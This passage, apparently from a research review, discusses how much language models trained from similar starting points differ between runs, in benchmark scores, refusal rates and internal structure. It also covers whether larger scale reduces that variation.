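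Researchers can also copy a model late in pretraining and train the copies separately. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches from one checkpoint and trained each on different text for the last 500 million tokens, at most 1% of what the model had already been trained on. After fine-tuning on instructions, the branches scored within about one point of each other on tests of refusal and general ability, but they ended up very different after the same further training.

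Models with similar test scores can therefore differ in ways that appear only with more training. But the branches had different data, so the experiment does not measure random variation. Late branches also share all training before the split. Kwok and colleagues found that small disturbances mattered most at the very start of training, so branches that differ only in their late data order would probably vary much less than separate runs.

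Small models can stand in for large ones for some purposes, such as comparing data recipes. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their data recipes using models with 150 million parameters, and for about 80% of pairs the better recipe was also better at one billion parameters, compared with 50% for guessing. But the small models only predict a recipe's average result and cannot predict how a particular large run will turn out.

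Small models can also give a rough idea of how much larger models vary between runs. For the recipe that Chang and colleagues tested at several sizes, the gap in correlation between copies of one run and different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. The link between projections and refusals was less consistent across sizes. It was 0.63 in the largest models and 0.49 at the same layer in the middle size. In the smallest models, which have fewer layers, it never rose above 0.34 at the last token. A structure that explains a behaviour in large models may therefore explain less of it in small ones, even when the behaviour varies about as much.

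Stopping runs early also saves money, but the ranking of the runs can still change after that point. In the image generators that Dufour and colleagues trained, the ranking of seeds a tenth of the way through training correlated with the final ranking at only 0.39 to 0.61.

### Does scale reduce the variation?

Today's leading models are far larger than any in these collections, and larger models might vary less between runs. Some evidence supports this. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on three separate samples of text, and the final loss, about 3.0, had a standard deviation of at most 0.003. In the ten seven-billion-parameter runs, the standard deviation was below one point on 11 of 13 benchmarks, and the other two had only 100 and 164 questions. Larger Pythia models also converged faster in the last phase of training.

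However, average scores are a poor way to detect differences in individual answers. Suppose that, on a test of 10,000 questions, there are 10% that one of two runs gets right and the other wrong, and that these differences are independent from question to question. The standard deviation of the scores would still be only

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or 0.22 points. Madaan and colleagues measured 0.21 points, averaged over training, on a test of about that size. Their results are therefore compatible with a good deal of disagreement between runs. On two of the other tests, all ten models were close to guessing, so these could not show a difference in ability.

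*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that test accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, and that much of this variation remained when only the initialisation differed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested an extra stage of training on artificial data, using three seeds at three billion parameters. The large benefits of this stage appeared with every seed, but its effect on the grammar test BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so even at that size a single run could give the wrong sign for a small effect.

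Dufour and colleagues found that the spread between seeds in their image generators stayed at about 1–2% of the average score for every model size and length of training. Deeper language models may vary more internally between runs, as Bali and colleagues found for attention heads. They also found that in later layers, the heads that varied most between runs tended to matter more to the model than others in the same layer. However, their largest models had only 124 million parameters.

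The evidence that scale reduces variation is strongest for average scores. For individual refusals, it covers models only up to one billion parameters, where runs agreed only slightly more than at 150 million. Scale could also change which behaviours vary. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, runs differed mainly near the threshold for acquiring an ability. If this holds more generally, larger models would give consistent results across runs on tasks where smaller models vary, but might vary on harder tasks. The ten runs at seven billion parameters would be enough for a first test, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the checkpoints from those runs were not public.
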